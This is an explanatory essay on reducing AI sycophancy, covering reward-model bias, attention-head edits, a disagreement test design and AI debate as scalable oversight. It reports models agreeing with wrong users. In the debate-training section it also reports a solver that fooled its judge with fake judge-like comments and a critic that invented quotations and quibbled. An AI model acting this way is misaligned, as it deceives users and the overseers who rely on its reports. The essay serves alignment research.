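A developer could also correct the reward model before using it to train an assistant. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions where each scored the right answer highest. The models favoured the answer the user suggested between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and 99.6% of the time when it was right. The researchers then removed a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to agreement with the user. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

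The same technique worked better on the reward models' bias against hedging. All five preferred a flatly stated wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and they were considerably less likely to choose a right answer when it was hedged. Removing the direction for hedging reduced this bias. That should help assistants disagree well, because a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores trains assistants to leave out qualifications even when including them would be best.

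Fein and colleagues found overcorrection here too. Developers had trained several of the newer reward models not to favour long answers, and these models penalised long correct answers when comparing them with shorter wrong ones.

Other researchers edit the assistant itself. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. They ran each question with and without a user's wrong opinion. Then they copied each head's output, one head at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few heads carried the opinion forward before the model reached an answer. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on questions without an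 opinion.

These heads carry information about what the user believes, so disabling them would probably make the model ignore correct opinions too. When the model backs down after "Are you sure?", it uses a largely different set of heads, which suppress its original answer. This may be why training against one kind of sycophancy can fail on another. After Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to reject wrong suggestions, it kept only 8% of its right answers when questioned, compared with 12% for the model without this training.

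Pandey found attention heads that respond to false statements, whether or not a user is pressing the model to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left the model's accuracy at judging facts almost unchanged, so a developer should leave them alone. The model had evidently detected many of the mistakes it agreed with, and an edit or further training might make it act on what it detects.

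So far, selective edits have had only modest success. Ma and colleagues calculated one steering direction for caving and another for accepting evidence, and removed from each the part it shared with the other. After this change, ten of 36 settings improved the acceptance of evidence without increasing caving, up from five. Another option is to steer the model only when it is likely to be right, but Lee points out that this approach is limited by how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

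### Anthropic's retraining of Claude

Anthropic found that Claude was especially sycophantic about relationships, so it wrote synthetic scenarios in which people ask for relationship advice and used them in training Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that the rate of sycophancy halved. This is encouraging because the result comes from a deployed model and concerns questions that have no agreed correct answer.

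The scenarios may not explain all of the improvement. Much else changes between two versions of Claude, and Anthropic did not compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the scenarios. The grading criteria also don't penalise unwarranted contradiction, so a model that doubted every user's account of their partner could score as well as one that had learned to recognise a one-sided account.

### A test for both errors

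A test of selective disagreement should start with pairs of messages that are as similar as possible, except that one has a true premise and the other a false one. For example, one user writes that a teaspoon holds 5 ml, and another writes that it holds 15 ml. Both use the same tone and ask for the same help, so an assistant that reacts only to the phrasing will treat them alike.

Each pair should appear in a low-stakes version, where the user is measuring soy sauce for a marinade, and a high-stakes version, where the user is measuring a child's medicine. The assistant should always correct the wrong figure for the medicine, but could reasonably let it pass in the marinade if the error would hardly affect the taste. If it disputes both equally often, it is ignoring the stakes. Some extra requests to check the label are acceptable with medicine, even when the user's figure is right, so the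 tester should count questions separately from flat contradictions.

The second part of the test concerns objections. After the assistant answers, the tester continues copies of the conversation, each with a different reply from the user.

| The user's objection | If the assistant's answer was right | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think that's right" | Recheck and keep it | Recheck and correct any error found |
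| An invented source or irrelevant reason | Keep it and say why the reason fails | Reject the reason, but correct any error found |
| Sound evidence or a new fact about the case | Change it only if the new fact alters the case | Correct it |

When the baker says she has set up a corporation, she adds a fact that could change the answer, because advice that was right for a sole proprietor might no longer apply. The assistant should have produced the wrong answers itself, because it might respond differently to mistakes a tester wrote for it. Only some of the objections should suggest another answer, because models seem to process these differently from objections that don't.

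To judge a training method, the developer should run the test on the model before and after training, and on a copy that received the same amount of training without the new examples. The test should use different subjects and differently worded objections from those in the training data. The developer should report what share of wrong premises and what share of sound ones the model contests at each level of stakes, along with its rates of caving and justified correction.

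The test needs more sound premises than wrong ones, because sound ones are more common in use. Suppose an assistant contests 80% of 400 wrong premises and 5% of 400 sound ones. The 5% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. If 10% of premises in use are wrong, that uncertainty alone means that between 56% and 75% of the assistant's disagreements could be warranted. With 1,600 sound premises, the range narrows to between 59% and 69%. The tester can produce the extra sound premises with little effort by writing several true versions of each false one.

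## What debate contributes

A developer can also create disagreement by assigning models opposing sides. In a debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides which is right. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way on questions too hard for people to judge without help.

### The rules of the game

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a method in which two models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each model should learn to expose flaws in the other's case.

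Suppose two models debate whether the baker owes tax on the profit she leaves in her account. The model arguing that she doesn't could point out that many owners pay no personal tax on profit they leave in the business. The other could reply that those owners have corporations. The baker knows she hasn't set up a corporation, so she can now judge the dispute, even though she couldn't have stated the rule herself.

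A debate can be short because it follows only the line of argument on which the two sides disagree. Suppose a model miscounts the prime numbers below a million. It must also give counts for the lower and upper halves that add up to its total, so at least one of those counts is wrong. Its opponent picks a wrong half, the model splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues show that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. PSPACE includes many problems whose answers probably nobody could check quickly without an opponent's help.

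The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper says only experiments can settle. In the paper's small experiment, a program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two competing models chose the pixels.

Irving and colleagues let both models give the same answer, but many later experiments assign them opposite answers. The disagreement rate is then always 100%, so it gives no information about who is right. The user learns something from the fact that assistant A contests a premise, but if a debater contests one because the rules require it, she can learn only from its arguments.

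### Debate compared with a single adviser

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on two-option questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Software marked which quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and responded to questions.

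| Help the judge received | Human judges' accuracy | Model judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges of debates became more accurate, but judges who heard only a consultant became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a consultant, so the finding matters for ordinary users. The comparison is harsh, though, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and few assistants do.

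*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models no stronger than it judged. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When only the debaters could read the source text, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. Much of the gain in the story experiment may therefore have come from quotations the judge could not otherwise see.

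Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser argued for the answer it believed. Without an opposing debater, judges accepted the adviser's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones. On questions that came without a source text, the opponent did not make judges more accurate overall, because the adviser was right 84% of the time. An opponent would be worth having only where accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

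### Where debate stands in 2026

People can still benefit from debates between much stronger models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy stayed about the same (51% before, 49% after).

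The gain from 41% to 58% is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. There were two possible answers, so a debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 58% is better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy on those rose from 51% to 58%, which could easily be chance.

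Their results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not quite significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, a model proposes an answer, another copy of the model acts as critic and decides whether to agree, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. Because the critic is free to agree, its disagreement is informative in a way that an assigned objection isn't.

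The table shows how much the judge's score improved when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. The last column shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the answer itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain (points) | Judge checked the answer, without and with a critic |
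|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, we can't tell from five pairings which matters more. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they got better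 at telling the two apart. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. The gain for the largest Qwen model halved with a simpler prompt.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model on the results of debates. The model played both a solver, which answered maths problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver was wrong. A weaker model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

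Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. The solver had learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an automatic answer checker, which developers lack for most questions, reached 77.3%.

The critic turned out worse. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Training rewarded it for contradicting the solver whether or not the solver was right. It learned to quibble over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge it invented quotations, and the judge often believed them, which casts doubt on the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. Before the researchers limited the length of its arguments,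 it won almost every debate by being verbose. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

The solver and critic shared weights, so a developer who trained an assistant this way would have to check that the critic's habits did not appear in ordinary conversations.

### When debaters agree too soon

In another kind of debate, models see one another's answers and revise their own, often without a judge. These models can be sycophantic towards each other. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested this with Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge and common-sense questions. When two models began with different answers and one was right, 55% to 86% of debates, depending on the models and questions, did not end with both giving the right answer. That includes debates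 where the models still disagreed at the end. By comparison, choosing at random between the two starting answers would have been right half the time.

The researchers then used prompts to make each model more of a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony, or a "troublemaker", which is willing to disagree. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst, and the best pairs often combined the two roles. When Qwen debated Llama on common-sense questions, two troublemakers did best, with 82.1% accuracy compared with 81.0% without the prompts. That was still below the 85.5% that Qwen, the better model, scored when asked once on its own.

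Adding a third model sometimes helped more. Two copies of Qwen and one of Llama scored 73.0% on the general knowledge questions, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone, though a simple majority vote might have produced much of that gain.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. Let *c* be the probability that a model that disagrees with the majority hides its view, and *a* the probability that a model that does so also adopts the majority's answer privately. Let *γ* be the net rate at which visible dissent moves models towards the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of models that are right by

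1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority grows only if this is above 1, which requires *c* to be less than *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the limit on *c* is about 55%. With those values, the correct minority grows by 16% in the next round if the group hides 40% of its dissent, and shrinks by 17% if it hides 70%.

In experiments that gave each model different clues, telling models to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent and increased the benefit of discussion. But when the researchers forced four models to state their private answers publicly, only GPT-4o mini benefited. The other three were already doing so and had no hidden dissent to reveal. Telling models to value correctness does not reliably help either. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising a reward for correct answers in the prompt did not reduce how often models switched from right answers to wrong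 ones.

A change of tone can also greatly alter how often models express disagreement while barely changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of current models discuss 50 political and social questions. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet more than 92% of their answers were the same at the end of the debates as at the start. These questions had no right answers, so keeping an answer was not a mistake.

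### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Organisations assigned people to disagree long before anyone tried it with AI. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether these devil's advocates are as useful as people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written. Two of them shared the participant's preference for low compensation. The third either agreed as well, sincerely favoured high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

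Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt them to think of more support for their original view. In a further experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of the solutions they proposed. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions. Ozan Varol (2018), summarising this research, writes that an appointed devil's advocate stimulated hardly more original thinking than having no dissenter.

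It is partly reasonable for people to respond differently to the same argument depending on whether it comes from a sincere dissenter or an appointed one. Sincere dissent shows that someone has considered the case and reached another conclusion, while an appointed dissenter would have objected anyway. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. An assistant required to meet a quota of objections would have the same problem.

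Devil's advocates may still be useful for examining a plan. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival plan. AI might also play the role better than people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and cites an experiment in which a language model acting as devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions. However, better arguments would not remove the whole disadvantage of appointed dissenters, since those in Nemeth's study used the same arguments as the sincere dissenters.

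### What one assistant can use

An assistant can argue the opposing case when a user asks for it. If it argues only that side, it becomes a consultant with an assigned answer, and a persuasive one could talk the user out of a sound plan. It should therefore present both sides, then say which it finds stronger so that the user can tell its judgement from the role-play. The main drawback is the time this takes. The debates that Carro and colleagues used ran to about 600 words, or two or three minutes' reading. That is worth spending before signing a lease, but the baker could look up the tax rule in less time. To show that the exercise works, a researcher would have to count the users who were corrected separately from those who were talked out of a right answer.

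An assistant could also debate a premise privately before it replies. The evidence suggests that it should draft an answer, get one independent critique and then decide, which takes about three model runs instead of one. Suppose this raised the share of wrong premises that assistant A contests from 80% to 90% without adding unwarranted contradictions. Over 1,000 messages, 100 of them with wrong premises, the assistant would use 2,000 extra runs to catch ten more mistakes, or 200 runs per mistake. A developer might consider that worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for help with wedding invitations.

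Even that gain is uncertain when one model plays every part. The successful judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues were weaker than their critics, and in the 2024 experiments debate lowered the accuracy of a judge as strong as the debaters. A critic that has a search tool or runs on a different model is more likely to have information the assistant lacks. A fair test would compare debate with the same assistant rechecking its answer alone for the same computing time, on both sound and wrong premises.

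Debate may be most useful for labelling training data. If a rater shares the baker's mistake, a critic could point out a missing tax line before the rater chooses between two forecasts. Irving and colleagues note that models trained this way need not debate when they answer users, so the user gets an ordinary reply. The burden falls on the developer and includes extra model runs, slower training and the work of stopping critics from quibbling or bluffing.

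Discussion of the labels among several models may not be enough on its own. It raised accuracy on all five datasets in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), but in *SLMJury* (2026), small models that debated their judgments of answers never beat the strongest model in the group, which was also cheaper to run alone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested their method only on maths and left its effect on sycophancy to future work. A developer could test that effect by training two copies of an assistant, one on labels from raters who had read a critique and the other on labels from raters who had not. If the critiques help, the first copy should correct wrong premises more often without contradicting sound ones more often.
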